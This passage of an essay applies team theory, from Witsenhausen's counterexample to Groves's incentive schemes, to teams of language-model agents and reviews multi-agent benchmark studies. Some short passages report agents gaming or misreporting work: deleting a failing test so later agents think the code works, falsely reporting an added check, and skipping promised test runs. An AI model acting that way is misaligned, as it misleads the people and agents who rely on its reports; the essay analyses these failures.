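To see why this helps, suppose member 1 observes *y*₁ and takes the action *d*₁ = *δ*₁(*y*₁). Member 2 observes both *y*₁ and a measurement *z* = *x* + *d*₁ + *v*, where *x* is part of the state and *v* is noise.

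1. Member 2 knows *y*₁ and the agreed rule *δ*₁, so it can calculate *d*₁.
2. It subtracts *d*₁ from *z*, which leaves *x* + *v*.
3. Both *y*₁ and *x* + *v* depend only on the world, and together they contain everything that member 2 knew before. The team is therefore equivalent to a static one.
4. If the state and the noise are normally distributed and the loss is quadratic and strictly convex, Radner's theorem applies. There is a single best set of rules, and each rule is linear: a member multiplies its observations by fixed weights and adds a constant. The team can find the weights by solving a set of linear equations.

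The first three steps work for any payoff, but they require members not to choose at random, because otherwise knowing what a member saw is not enough to work out what it did. Language models usually do choose at random, so the next component needs a model's output as well as the record of what the model saw.

Suppose an agent reads a customer's contract and then removes three fields from an order form. If the next agent receives only the form, it can't tell whether the contract forbids those fields or the first agent deleted them by mistake. If it also receives the contract and the first agent's instructions, it can check. An ideal member would lose nothing by receiving the full record, but engineers disagree about how much of it to give to real models.

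The record also has to arrive in time. In one of Ho and Chu's examples, two controllers run linked systems and share their observations one step late. This is still partially nested, because an action also takes one step to affect the other system. If a third system is linked to the first only through the second, the first and third controllers can share theirs two steps late. Likewise, the record of an AI agent's action should reach other agents no later than the action's effects do. If two agents maintain linked services but exchange logs only once a day, each will react to changes it can't explain until the next exchange.

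### Witsenhausen's counterexample

In 1968 the control theorist Hans Witsenhausen showed what can happen when the second member does not know what the first one knew. Before then, it was natural to expect linear rules to be best whenever the system was linear, the noise normal and the cost quadratic. His problem meets all three conditions:

1. Member 1 sees a number *x*₀, which has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation *σ*.
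2. Member 1 shifts it to a new value *x*₁ and pays *k*² times the square of the shift.
3. Member 2 sees *x*₁ + *v*, where the noise *v* has a normal distribution with variance 1. It makes a guess *g* and pays the squared error.

The team wants to minimize the total expected cost:

*k*² E[(*x*₁ − *x*₀)²] + E[(*x*₁ − *g*)²]

Rotkowitz (2008) notes in *On Information Structures, Convexity, and Linear Optimality* that this differs from a standard control problem only because member 2 can't see what member 1 saw. If member 2 could also see *x*₀, the cost would be zero, because member 1 would leave the number alone and member 2 would repeat it.

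Researchers usually compare rules at *k* = 0.2 and *σ* = 5, where the penalty for a shift is 0.04 times its square. If member 1 does nothing, member 2's best guess has an expected squared error of 25/26, or about 0.962. If member 1 always shifts the number to 0, member 2 can guess perfectly, but the expected penalty for the shifts is 1.

Linear rules barely improve on this. If member 1 multiplies *x*₀ by a fixed number *a*, and member 2 makes the best guess from its reading, the cost is

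(1 − *a*)² + 25*a*²/(1 + 25*a*²)

The cost has two minima, at *a* ≈ 0.96 and *a* ≈ 0.04, and is exactly 0.96 at both. Member 1 leaves the number almost unchanged at the first minimum and removes nearly all of it at the second. Values of *a* in between give a higher cost because the shifts and the errors are both large.

Witsenhausen's own rule is much better. Member 1 shifts every positive number to 5 and every negative number to −5. These two values are ten noise standard deviations apart, so member 2 can almost always tell which one it is seeing. The penalty for the shifts is 0.404, and the guessing errors add only about 0.00002.

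More levels reduce the cost further, because member 1 doesn't have to shift each number as far. *Numerical Evaluation of Exact Person-by-Person Optimal Nonlinear Control Strategies* (2020) describes a rule in which member 1 moves each number close to the nearest of seven levels, at about 0, ±6.5, ±13.2 and ±19.9. Most shifts are at most about 3.3, and the noise exceeds 3.3 in either direction only about once in a thousand times. Placing the levels much closer together would make the shifts smaller, but member 2 would confuse neighbouring levels more often.

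| What member 1 does with *x*₀ | Total cost |
|---|---|
| Shifts it to 0 | 1 |
| Leaves it alone | 0.962 |
| Multiplies it by the best fixed number | 0.960 |
| Shifts it to 5 or −5 | 0.404 |
| Shifts it towards one of several levels (best known rule) | 0.167 |

The team does slightly better if member 1 moves each number about 96 percent of the way to its level instead of all the way, because member 1 saves more on the shifts than member 2 loses in accuracy. The resulting rule looks like a staircase with slightly sloping steps rather than flat ones.

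Member 1's action therefore changes the number and also lets member 2 work out what the number is. Control theorists call this second effect signalling. It works only because the team agreed on the levels beforehand. For either member, the best reply to a linear rule is another linear rule, so member 1 would gain nothing by switching to a staircase if member 2 kept its linear rule. Both of the best linear pairs are therefore person-by-person optimal. A designer who started from either pair and improved one rule at a time would stay at a cost of 0.96, almost six times the best known.

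Rotkowitz connects the two linear minima to partial nesting. For the kind of problem that Ho and Chu studied, he proves that partial nesting is equivalent to a condition called quadratic invariance, which makes the search for the best linear rules convex. When the information is partially nested, that search can't get stuck at a poor local minimum, and no nonlinear rules do better than the linear ones it finds.

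### How low the cost can go

Kron, Gattami and colleagues (2012), in *Iterative Source-Channel Coding Approach to Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, reached a value of 0.16692 on the benchmark, and later searches have barely lowered it. Some recent methods did slightly worse, such as a seven-step rule from Telsang, Djouadi and Charalambous (2025), in *General Decentralized Stochastic Optimal Control via Change of Measure*, which reached 0.1712.

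Nobody has shown that 0.167 is close to the minimum. According to *Local Optimality of Almost Piecewise-Linear Quantizers for Witsenhausen's Problem* (2016), it was 12.5 times a proven lower bound, which would put that bound at about 0.013. The standard methods for finding an exact solution don't apply. Telsang and colleagues explain that dynamic programming fails because member 2 doesn't have member 1's observation, and that the calculus of variations is hard to use because member 2's observation depends on member 1's rule.

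Lu and Li (2026) studied when signalling is worthwhile at all. In *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, they proved that linear rules are best exactly when *k* is at or above a threshold that depends on *σ*. The threshold is zero when *σ* is at most ½, because the noise then hides most of what member 1 could signal. It rises towards 2 as *σ* grows, and their formula gives about 1.98 at *σ* = 5. The benchmark's *k* of 0.2 is far below that, so the penalty on shifts is small enough for signalling to be worthwhile.

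Lu and Li proved that, below the threshold, no finite combination of polynomials, exponentials, logarithms and case distinctions can express member 1's best rule exactly. So no staircase with finitely many straight steps is exactly optimal, although one may come very close. Lu and Li expect numerical approximation to remain the most practical approach.

### Edits as messages

An agent that edits a shared file is in a similar position to member 1. Suppose it can fix a fault with a short, unusual piece of code or a longer one that follows the project's normal pattern. The short version may be better if no other agent will read the code. But if another agent has to extend it without knowing about the original fault, the longer version may be worth the extra work, because that agent is less likely to misread it. The project's normal patterns correspond to the levels in the staircase, and both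 agents have to know them.

An edit can also mislead other agents. If one agent deletes a failing test, the next sees every test pass and may conclude that the code works. That conclusion would be sound if the team's rule were never to delete a failing test. Likewise, if one agent adds the prefix "old" to files it plans to compare with new versions, another may think the prefix marks files that can be deleted.

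Witsenhausen's members can communicate only through their actions, but most AI agents have other ways. An agent that can leave a clear note should usually write down what it knows instead of distorting its work to convey it. The example is therefore most relevant to systems where later agents see only the files or don't read the notes reliably. Even there, it can't be used to work out how much effort an agent should spend on readable code, because nobody has measured the equivalents of *k* and *σ* for such systems.

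### Two coding agents on separate branches

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), the best-known experiment on coding agents that work in parallel, let agents write to each other freely but did not let them see each other's edits. It has 652 tasks built from 12 open-source software libraries. Each task asks two agents to add different new features to the same code. The features are compatible but usually affect overlapping parts of the code. In 77 percent of the tasks, even the researchers' own correct solutions conflicted when a program tried to merge them.

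Each agent saw only its own feature's description and worked on its own branch, a separate copy of the code. It could send a message at any time, and the other agent received the message at its next step. When both finished, a program merged their changes and ran the tests for both features. A small language model resolved trivial conflicts, such as differences in formatting. For comparison, a single agent added both features.

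| Model | One agent | Pair without messages | Pair with messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.3% | 27.9% | 27.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47.1% | 27.3% | 25.9% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36.2% | 14.9% | 14.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 21.6% | 14.7% | 13.3% |
| Qwen3 30B Instruct | 6.3% | 3.4% | 4.6% |

Across the five models, pairs of agents that could exchange messages completed 46 percent fewer tasks than single agents. All these models date from 2025 and have much stronger successors, so the success rates are weak evidence about current systems.

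The agents' edits did not affect what their partners saw, so the edits could not act as signals. Only the messages made the team dynamic, in team theory's terms. Without messages, some loss is unavoidable even for ideal members, because each has to write code that fits with code it can't see. Ideal members could avoid this loss entirely by using messages. One could send its feature's description to the other and leave its own branch unchanged, and the other could then add both features like the single agent. The scoring allowed this, since it tested only the merged code. The gap between a single agent and a pair with messages therefore comes from how the models used their information and from the prompt, which told each agent to implement its own feature.

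The messages changed the agents' behaviour. Pairs spent up to a fifth of their steps on communication, and for most of the models, their branches conflicted less often than without messages. Conflicts occurred in 29 percent of pairs in which an agent stated a plan in its first message, compared with 51 percent of other pairs. But a simple merging program that kept both sides of each conflict removed most of the advantage of messaging. Under ordinary merging, GPT-5 pairs passed 20.4 percent of tasks with messages and 13.9 percent without them. When the program kept both sides, they passed 26.6 percent with messages and 26.7 percent without them.

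Khatua and colleagues explain this by distinguishing agreement about where to edit from agreement about what to write. In one task, two agents had to extend a function that groups items in a list. The first was to add an option that made the grouping case-sensitive, and the second an option that reversed the order. They exchanged ten messages totaling over 3,000 words, mostly about line numbers. To avoid a conflict, the second agent planned to add both options itself, but it reported the wrong default for the case option. The first agent had mentioned the correct default, and neither noticed the difference.

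The prompt may explain much of this focus on line numbers. It told agents that they "must prevent any merge conflicts" and should specify exact file paths and line numbers. It did not tell them to send their partner the feature's description, which would have brought the team closer to partial nesting. Khatua and colleagues conclude that better prompts help only marginally, but they had developed this prompt largely to prevent conflicts and unclear handovers. In Sun and colleagues' divided puzzles, the four instructions recovered over a third of the loss, which suggests that a prompt aimed at shared understanding might do more.

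### Broken promises and wrong expectations

To find out why pairs failed, Khatua and colleagues read the records of 50 failed runs and assigned each to one of three causes:

- In 42 percent, an agent had clearly described its work, but its partner acted as if that work would not exist.
- In 32 percent, an agent did not do what it had promised, or its promise was too vague for the partner to rely on.
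- In 26 percent, communication broke down, for example because an agent did not answer a direct question.

With only 50 runs, chance could easily change the order of these causes. Assigning each run to a single cause also takes judgement, because a broken promise can lead to a wrong expectation.

In failures of the first kind, the agent had received the information it needed, so the information structure did not cause them. In one task, an agent told its partner that it would add a pattern for recognizing identifiers and warned that adding the same pattern would cause a conflict. The partner replied that it would add the complete section, including that pattern. The partner's version lacked the curly braces that the tests required, and the merged code kept it. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) retells this exchange as an example of how fluent messages can hide a failure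 to coordinate. Unanswered questions are not due to the information structure either, since the channel was open and the partner could have replied.

Separate branches only partly explain broken promises. One agent promised to add a check at lines 100 to 104 and later reported that it had finished, but the merged code did not contain the check. The separate branches prevented its partner from discovering the error before the merge, but they do not explain the false report, because the agent could see its own files. Being able to verify a partner's work is therefore valuable for real agents. Classical team theory leaves out this value because its ideal members follow the rules they have agreed on.

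Khatua and colleagues suspect that training contributes to the problem. Developers train models to look for evidence instead of trusting unsupported claims, but an agent on a separate branch often has only its partner's claims. They did not test this explanation, and the agent that trusted a false report had the opposite problem.

Some pairs did coordinate well, usually by making specific commitments. They divided a file by line number, confirmed who would do which part, or chose between two fully described plans. Stanford HAI reports that the researchers want to train models for this kind of cooperation and to add ways to verify promises, more frequent checks of the merged code, and screen sharing.

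One could test how much the separate branches matter by repeating the tasks with each agent able to read its partner's branch. If missing code remained just as common, the agents' inability to check each other's work would not be the main problem. The agents would also learn from each other's unfinished edits, so a half-written function could mislead a partner just as a false report could.

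## Splitting work among members with limited computation

The theorem that a network cannot outperform a single decision maker with the same evidence assumes that the decision maker has unlimited computation. The main objection to applying classical team theory to language models is that they don't meet this assumption. A model can read only a limited amount in one call, takes time for each step, and often makes more mistakes as its input grows. Splitting a task among several calls may therefore help even if it adds no new evidence.

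A model can't imitate a whole network in the way the theorem's proof requires if it can't hold all the evidence or can't finish all the steps in time. The theorem therefore doesn't limit how far a network might outperform such a model.

Suppose the answer to a question is in one sentence in one of ten documents. A model finds the sentence 60 percent of the time when it reads all ten documents together, and 95 percent when it reads only the right one. If ten workers read one document each, the right sentence reaches the orchestrator 95 percent of the time. If each of the other nine workers reports something irrelevant 5 percent of the time, the orchestrator receives at least one irrelevant report in 37 percent of cases. But even if it picked at random among the reports it received, it would be right 76 percent of the time.

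### Adding numbers in a tree

Radner took up limited computation in his later work on hierarchies. He modelled an organization as a network of processors that each need time for a simple operation, such as adding two numbers. One adder needs 63 steps to add 64 numbers. With 32 adders, each adds one pair in the first round, which leaves 32 sums. The next rounds leave 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, so the total is ready after six rounds.

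Both arrangements perform 63 additions and arrive at the same total. The tree is better only because it finishes sooner, which matters if the answer loses value with time. Classical team theory leaves out this benefit because it assumes that members compute instantly.

A smaller team can get most of the benefit. Eight adders can each sum eight numbers in seven steps and then combine their results in three more rounds. The last column of the table shows the effect of adding five steps each time an adder hands a sum to another.

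| Adders | Steps with instant handovers | Steps with slow handovers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63 | 63 |
| 2 | 32 | 37 |
| 4 | 17 | 27 |
| 8 | 10 | 25 |
| 16 | 7 | 27 |
| 32 | 6 | 31 |

With slow handovers, eight adders finish sooner than 32, because a larger team needs more rounds of handovers.

Addition is unusually easy to divide among members because a partial sum is about as short as each of the numbers added and contains everything the next adder needs. A summary of several documents rarely contains everything the next model needs, so a tree of language models usually works faster or handles more text than a single model but loses some detail.

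### Amdahl's law

Many tasks also contain steps that have to happen in order. Amdahl's law, from computer engineering, gives the greatest possible speed-up when a share *p* of the work can run in parallel on *s* processors:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Suppose a job takes one agent 100 minutes, and 80 minutes of it can run in parallel. Five agents can finish that part in 16 minutes, but the other 20 minutes of work can't be split. The job takes 36 minutes, a speed-up of about 2.8. The speed-up can't exceed 5 however many agents join. Amdahl's law assumes that the agents divide the parallel work evenly and spend no time coordinating.

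Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, tested the limit that Amdahl's law sets on a team's speedup, using programming projects with 20 subtasks each. Eighteen of the subtasks were independent in highly parallel projects, ten in mixed projects and four in highly serial projects. Each team had one to five copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2. By Amdahl's law, five agents could work at most 3.6 times as fast as one on the highly parallel projects, 1.7 times on the mixed ones and 1.2 times on the highly serial ones.

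In the first experiment, the researchers assigned the subtasks in advance. Speed-ups followed the predicted order, with the largest on parallel projects and almost none on serial ones. Even on parallel projects, the teams' speed-ups were generally below the law's upper limit, though the shortfall for Claude Sonnet 4.6 could have been due to chance. Results below an upper limit support the law only weakly, so the order of the speed-ups is better evidence for it.

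In the second experiment, agents chose their own subtasks and discussed who would do what. The median speed-up fell from 1.36 to 0.88, so these teams were typically slower than a single agent. Agents edited the same file at the same time, rewrote files a teammate had finished, and started subtasks before the code they depended on existed. The median number of failed tests rose from 4 to 19. One advantage of choosing subtasks freely was that fast agents could take over work from slow ones, and the median wait for the slowest teammate fell from 2.6 to 1.4 seconds.

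Mieczkowski and colleagues divided the work for the assigned teams beforehand, so no central agent used time and tokens to do it. Their comparison, which they present as one between centralized and decentralized teams, therefore shows the value of a good rule agreed in advance, like labels that determine which file each of two identical copies takes. It probably overstates what a team would gain from an orchestrator.

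On serial projects, the assigned teams worked only 1.1 times as fast as a single agent but used an average of 5.8 times as many tokens.

### Distributed computing as a rival theory

Mieczkowski and colleagues propose distributed computing, the study of many machines working together, as the theoretical basis for designing teams of language models. They point out that in both kinds of system, each agent or machine has access only to its local state, communicates through messages, works at the same time as the others, and can fail. Computer scientists have studied the resulting problems for decades and developed remedies, such as giving a slow task to two machines and taking whichever result arrives first.

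Distributed computing theory covers delays, crashes and conflicting edits, which classical team theory omits. It gives less guidance on what a member should do with partial information. In the experiments by Mieczkowski and colleagues, every subtask came with a required output and a test, so no agent had to judge how useful a fact was or how far to adjust its own choice to a partner's. They also acknowledge that, unlike ordinary computing systems, agents write in ambiguous natural language and often fail by giving plausible but wrong answers rather than by crashing. A designer could use distributed computing to schedule the work and team theory to choose what each member should know.

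### Five architectures on six benchmarks

Neither theory says how often teams of real models do better than one model. The broadest comparison so far is by Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. They held the task prompts, tools and computing budgets constant and varied only the communication structure and the strength of the model. The study covers 260 configurations of six benchmarks, five architectures and three families of models. The architectures were:

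- a single agent
- independent agents, whose outputs a program joins without comparing them
- a centralized team, in which an orchestrator directs workers
- a decentralized team, in which all the agents debate with one another
- a hybrid, with an orchestrator and some direct messages between workers

The preprint *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) gives results for each benchmark, and the table shows its average success rates. The nine models ranged from GPT-5 nano and Gemini 2.0 Flash to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all of which now have stronger successors.

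| Benchmark | Single agent | Independent team | Centralized team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis (Finance Agent) | 35% | 55% | 63% |
| Web research (BrowseComp-Plus) | 32% | 21% | 32% |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench) | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| Software repair (SWE-bench Verified) | 52% | 44% | 51% |
| Crafting in *Minecraft* (PlanCraft) | 57% | 17% | 28% |
| Office tasks (Workbench) | 63% | 56% | 62% |

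Decentralized teams did slightly better than single agents on web research, where they scored 35 percent, and on office tasks, where they scored 66 percent. Every kind of team did much better than a single agent on financial analysis and much worse on crafting.

Kim and colleagues used records of the runs to explain this contrast. To make a wall in *Minecraft*, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials into place and crafted the wall. A centralized team split the recipe, the inventory and the crafting among three agents, although any of them could have looked up the recipe immediately and all of them could see the inventory. Dividing the work brought in no new evidence and used part of the budget on messages. In financial analysis, one agent could study news and regulation while another read company filings and a third assessed a merger's effect on operations. A single agent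 searched these sources one after another and did not cover them well.

The financial result is therefore weak evidence that teams can help without new information. All the systems had the same search tools, but what an agent learns depends on what it looks up. If three workers together read more of the relevant documents than one agent does, the team has more information. The theorem compares the team with a decision maker who has read everything the workers read, which the single agent had not.

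The comparison also depends on what "equal budgets" means. The preprint reports that all systems averaged the same number of reasoning tokens, about 4,800 per attempt. To keep the total equal, Kim and colleagues gave each team member fewer steps than a single agent. But the budgets can't have been equal if every token is counted. Across all the benchmarks, single agents succeeded 46.6 percent of the time and centralized teams 46.3 percent, yet the single agents had three times as many successes per token, so the teams must have used more tokens.

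The preprint also reports that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times, which is easy to misread because the figure is an estimate of the extra work caused by poor coordination. In the preprint's count of failed tasks, teams failed on only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many as single agents.

### The 45 percent threshold

The main conclusion of Kim and colleagues is that coordination helps less as the single agent improves. They fitted an equation that predicts a system's success rate from properties of the model, the task and the team. In standardized units, the preprint gives the effect of adding agents as

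0.040 − 0.236*b*

where *b* is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations above the average. The effect is positive for low values of *b* and reaches zero at *b* = 0.17, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45 percent. Above that point, more agents should make the system worse.

The threshold correctly predicted whether teams would help in 15 of 16 validation cases (94 percent), each of which paired a model with SWE-bench Verified or Terminal-Bench. The full equation correctly predicted the best architecture for 87 percent of configurations held out from the fit. The journal article calls the threshold "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle".

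There are several reasons not to rely on the exact figure. The 95 percent confidence interval for the number 0.040 runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so even if 0.236 is exactly right, the threshold could be anywhere from 0.3 standard deviations below the average success rate to 0.7 above it. Each of the 16 validation cases used only 20 tasks, and the final equation was fitted to data that included both validation benchmarks. On Workbench, decentralized teams did slightly better than single agents, even though single agents were well above the threshold.

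Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, point out that the term with 0.236 is no longer statistically significant after correcting for correlation between results from the same benchmark. The single agent's success rate remains a significant predictor in its own right, but this mostly means that teams do well on tasks that single agents also do well on, not that teams stop helping.

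Part of the decline would appear even without any real effect. A team can improve on an agent that already succeeds 90 percent of the time by at most ten percentage points. If chance makes a single agent's measured score too high, it also makes the team's measured gain too small.

A declining benefit makes sense if computation is limited. As a model gets closer to using its evidence perfectly on a task, like the ideal reasoner in the theorem, it leaves fewer mistakes for an extra member to correct. A weak model leaves more mistakes for others to catch, but its teammates are then weak too.

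### Testing the rule with customers

Yang and Shi tested the rule on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. A single agent talked to the customer, consulted the company's policy and used its database. In the team, an orchestrator talked to the customer, a second agent operated the database and a third advised on policy. All three ran on the same model as the single agent and shared a limit on the tokens they could write.

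Over about 7,950 conversations, the team scored an average of 28 points lower than the single agent (95 percent confidence interval 12 to 44) in the 12 combinations of model and company in the main analysis. In the two cases where the rule predicted that the team would do better, the team did worse by 13 and 22 points. With no token limit, the team at best matched the single agent while using 5.5 times as many tokens. It also made about as many wrong changes to the database as the single agent, although preventing these was the main reason for adding a policy adviser.

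The single agent had all the evidence the team had, and the team's information structure was worse. The orchestrator planned without seeing the descriptions of the database tools, which only the database agent had. Only about a quarter of the orchestrator's orders to change the database were carried out exactly as written. Yang and Shi had designed a fix but did not run it in the full experiment, so a better team might have lost by less. They also found that in one case close to the threshold, switching to a different simulated customer turned a tie into a ten-point win for the team.

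According to Yang and Shi, Tran and Kiela found similar results on questions that require several steps of reasoning. With equal thinking budgets, a single agent was best or tied for best at every budget except the smallest.

### Workers that read for an orchestrator

The best-known case for orchestrators with workers is Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025), which describes the company's own product. A lead agent plans a search and starts sub-agents to look into different parts of the question. On Anthropic's internal research test, a team led by Claude Opus 4 with Claude Sonnet 4 sub-agents outperformed Opus 4 alone by 90.2 percent. In one example, the task was to find the board members of every information-technology company in the S&P 500. The team divided up the companies and succeeded, while the single agent searched for them one by one and failed.

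The team in this comparison probably used nearly four times as many tokens as the single agent. Anthropic found that a single agent typically uses about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many. Token use alone explained 80 percent of the variation in scores on a web-browsing test. Much of the team's advantage may therefore come from reading more, which a single agent could also do given enough time and room in its context window.

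Workers help most by easing the limit on how much text the lead agent can hold. Suppose a model can hold 200,000 tokens, and ten workers each read 150,000 tokens of web pages and return a 2,000-token summary. The lead agent then receives 20,000 tokens that summarize 1.5 million. Each summary is a garbling of the pages the worker read, and an ideal reasoner would rather have the pages. But the lead agent could hold only about an eighth of them, and summaries of all the pages may be more useful to it than the full text of a few.

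The same division works less well when the parts have to fit together. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team had swarms of agents build computer games for 12 hours, with a shared forum and code repository. Some swarms were told only to form teams, others were told which kinds of team to form, and in a third version one agent acted as chief executive. The choice of prompt made little difference. All the games were bad: their interfaces were confusing, and none ran at a speed suitable for people.

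According to a summary on the blog gu-log, a later Anthropic guide lists three situations in which several agents do better than one: when irrelevant material would fill an agent's context, when work can run in parallel, and when subtasks need specialists. The first two concern limited context space and time, so extra agents can help in those situations even if they have no extra evidence.

### One agent that writes

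Also in June 2025, Walden Yan of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, argued against building multi-agent systems. The blog post *Context Engineering* (2025) quotes his first principle: "Share context, and share full agent traces, not just individual messages". His second is that actions carry implicit decisions, and conflicting decisions lead to bad results.

Yan's example is building a copy of *Flappy Bird*, a game in which the player steers a bird between pipes. One agent builds the background and another builds the bird. The first may choose a style that suits a different game, and the second may make a bird that neither matches the background nor moves correctly. In an interview that September, *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), Yan compared dividing a task this way to a game of telephone, in which information gets lost as people pass it on.

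Both principles have close counterparts in team theory. Sharing the full record makes the information partially nested in Ho and Chu's sense, and the conflicting styles are like the mismatched record formats. Yan's solution was to have one agent do the work in sequence, so that each decision could take the earlier ones into account. This works only while the record fits in the agent's context and the agent can still use it well.

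Yan's argument also depended on how well models could communicate at the time. The forum post *evaluating the hype insights on multi agent system* quotes his account of earlier coding tools in which a large model described an edit and a small one applied it. The small model often misread slightly ambiguous instructions, so developers mostly went back to using one model for both steps.

In April 2026, Cognition said that the situation had changed and that Devin now used several agents for some purposes. According to a summary by the software company ZenML, one agent reviews proposed code changes, one model can consult another, and a manager agent directs others on tasks lasting up to a week. The reviewer found an average of two bugs per proposed change, and 58 percent of the bugs were severe. These figures do not show how many of its reports were false alarms. ZenML adds that it is still difficult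 to train models to delegate and communicate well.

Cognition remained concerned about conflicting decisions. Its new rule, as gu-log describes it, allows only one agent at a time to write code, while the others contribute information and advice. Anthropic's research workers also fit this rule, because they read web pages without changing them. Workers that only read can't overwrite one another's work or leave behind conflicting decisions. In the experiments by Khatua and colleagues, both agents in each pair wrote code, and their changes often conflicted.

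Cognition's reviewer, like the fresh reviewer in *Cross-Context Review*, starts without the record of how the author wrote the code. If it also has no information the author lacked, the problems it finds are evidence that extra components can help by reasoning again about the same material. They would not show that a team does better than one model that rereads its own work without that record.

### Many attempts at one problem

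In all these cases, workers may have gathered different evidence or done different parts of the task. Meng and Zhang (2026), in *ODSA*, published in November, removed both possibilities. Their workers all attempt the same problem, with the same model and no tools, and remember nothing from earlier calls. An orchestrator, which never attempts the problem itself, chooses among three actions:

- **Discover** asks a new worker to solve the problem with an approach that the orchestrator suggests.
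- **Compare** gives a worker several earlier solutions and asks it for the best answer, which may be a new one.
- **Accept** proposes a solution as final. A worker then tries to refute it, and the search continues if it succeeds.

The researchers tested three models on 50 questions from Humanity's Last Exam and on 50 programming problems. The table compares a single attempt with the orchestrated system.

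| Test | Model | One attempt | ODSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Gemma 4 31B | 42.7% | 60.7% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-OSS-120B | 45.3% | 50.0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 62.0% | 75.3% |
| Programming | Gemma 4 31B | 81.3% | 95.3% |
| Programming | GPT-OSS-120B | 86.7% | 90.0% |
| Programming | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 98.7% | 99.3% |

With only 50 problems in each test, the smaller gains could be chance, but the larger ones probably are not. They show that extra calls can help real models without extra evidence. Each call already used the model's highest reasoning setting, so a designer could not have obtained the same gain by raising it. The theorem still holds, because an ideal reasoner would have found the best answer on its first attempt.

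The gains cost 9 to 22 times as much as a single attempt. On Humanity's Last Exam, each additional right answer from Gemma cost about 24 cents. On the programming problems, where DeepSeek was already almost always right, each additional right answer cost more than $10. As with messages, the extra calls are worthwhile only if an additional right answer is worth more than it costs.

Much of the gain did not require an orchestrator. In a simpler method at about the same cost, the model makes several independent attempts, then reads them all in one further call and writes an answer. This method raised accuracy by an average of 7.4 points, compared with 9.0 for ODSA. Removing the orchestrator's suggested approaches lowered DeepSeek's score on Humanity's Last Exam by 3.3 points but raised GPT-OSS's by 7.3.

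Meng and Zhang attribute ODSA's advantage to how well it chooses among answers. When at least one worker had found the right answer, ODSA returned it 81 to 82 percent of the time, compared with 53 to 69 percent for majority voting. This comparison somewhat favours ODSA. Dividing each method's accuracy by these rates shows that, with Gemma, the attempts used for voting included a right answer on about 84 percent of questions, compared with 75 percent for ODSA. The additional questions probably include some hard ones where only one attempt in many succeeded. A majority vote discards such an answer, although a worker that reads the competing solutions has a chance to recognize it.

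## When components do not act on a shared goal

Splitting work among components helps only if they all work towards the same result. This is the assumption that defines a team, and a component can depart from it in three ways:

- It pursues something else. A seller's agent, for example, may hold back a fact that a buyer's agent needs.
- It misreads its goal. An agent that should make a program run faster may make the code shorter instead.
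- It accepts the goal but does not act on it. An agent may agree to run the tests before finishing, then finish without running them.

The first departure turns the team problem into a game. The second can still fit team theory if the instruction was ambiguous, because the user's intent is then a part of the state of the world that the component observes imperfectly. Team theory does not cover the third, because it assumes that members carry out the rules they have agreed on.

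All three can occur in the two-worker example. With *k* = 1, each worker should choose half of its own requirement, for an expected loss of 1. Suppose worker 2 does this and worker 1 may not:

| Worker 1 | Its choice | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| follows the agreed rule | *x*₁/2 | 1 |
| cares only about its own fit | *x*₁ | 1.5 |
| wrongly believes that *k* = 3 | *x*₁/4 | 1.125 |
| agrees to the rule but leaves its number at 0 | 0 | 1.5 |

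A selfish worker and an idle one cause the same loss, so an investigator can't tell them apart from the team's score. The investigator has to look at how worker 1's choices vary with its requirement, or change the worker's instructions or rewards and see what happens.

### Payments that make employees act as a team

Economists have mostly studied the first departure. Groves (1973), in *Incentives in Teams*, asked how the head of an organization could pay employees who care only about their pay so that they would behave as a team. He compared three schemes:

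- Under the paid-worker scheme, an employee receives a wage for doing the right thing and nothing otherwise. The head has to know what the right thing was.
- Under profit sharing, each employee receives a salary and a fixed share of the organization's payoff. The head needs to know only the payoff, but one employee's mistake lowers everyone's pay.
- Under the own-profit scheme, each manager keeps the profit of their own unit. The head adds the profit that the other units should make, judging by all the managers' reports, and subtracts a fixed charge.

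Suppose the head can give a machine to one of two units. The machine would earn 6 in unit A and 10 in unit B, but only each unit's manager knows that unit's figure. If managers keep their own unit's profit, A's manager gains by claiming that the machine would earn 12 there. Under the own-profit scheme, leaving out the fixed charge, A's manager receives 10 if B gets the machine and 6 if A does, and so does better by reporting the truth.

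Groves proved that this scheme works even if the head can't check the reports. His proof requires that the units' profits add up to the organization's payoff, that each unit's profit depends only on the decisions of its manager and the head, and that the managers' private observations are independent. Two agents writing halves of one program don't meet the second condition, because each half is useless unless it fits the other, but profit sharing doesn't require that condition.

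### Sharing one output

In Groves's model, employees have no private reason to avoid work, so even a tiny share of the payoff aligns them. In *Moral Hazard in Teams*, the economist Bengt Holmström (1982) considered members who bear a private cost of effort that nobody else can observe, and who are therefore not a team in Marschak and Radner's sense. He proved that if such members divide exactly what they produce among themselves, no division rule makes the best levels of effort an equilibrium.

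For example, suppose two members produce *e*₁ + *e*₂, and an effort of *e* costs a member *e*²/2. A small increase in effort adds 1 to output per unit and costs *e* per unit, so the net gain is largest when each member supplies an effort of 1. They then produce 2 at a total cost of 1, for a net gain of 1. But if each receives half of the output, each stops at an effort of ½, because any more would cost the member more than it brings in, and the net gain falls to ¾. Each member would supply 1 only if it received the full value of whatever it added, which is impossible when the two divide the output between them.

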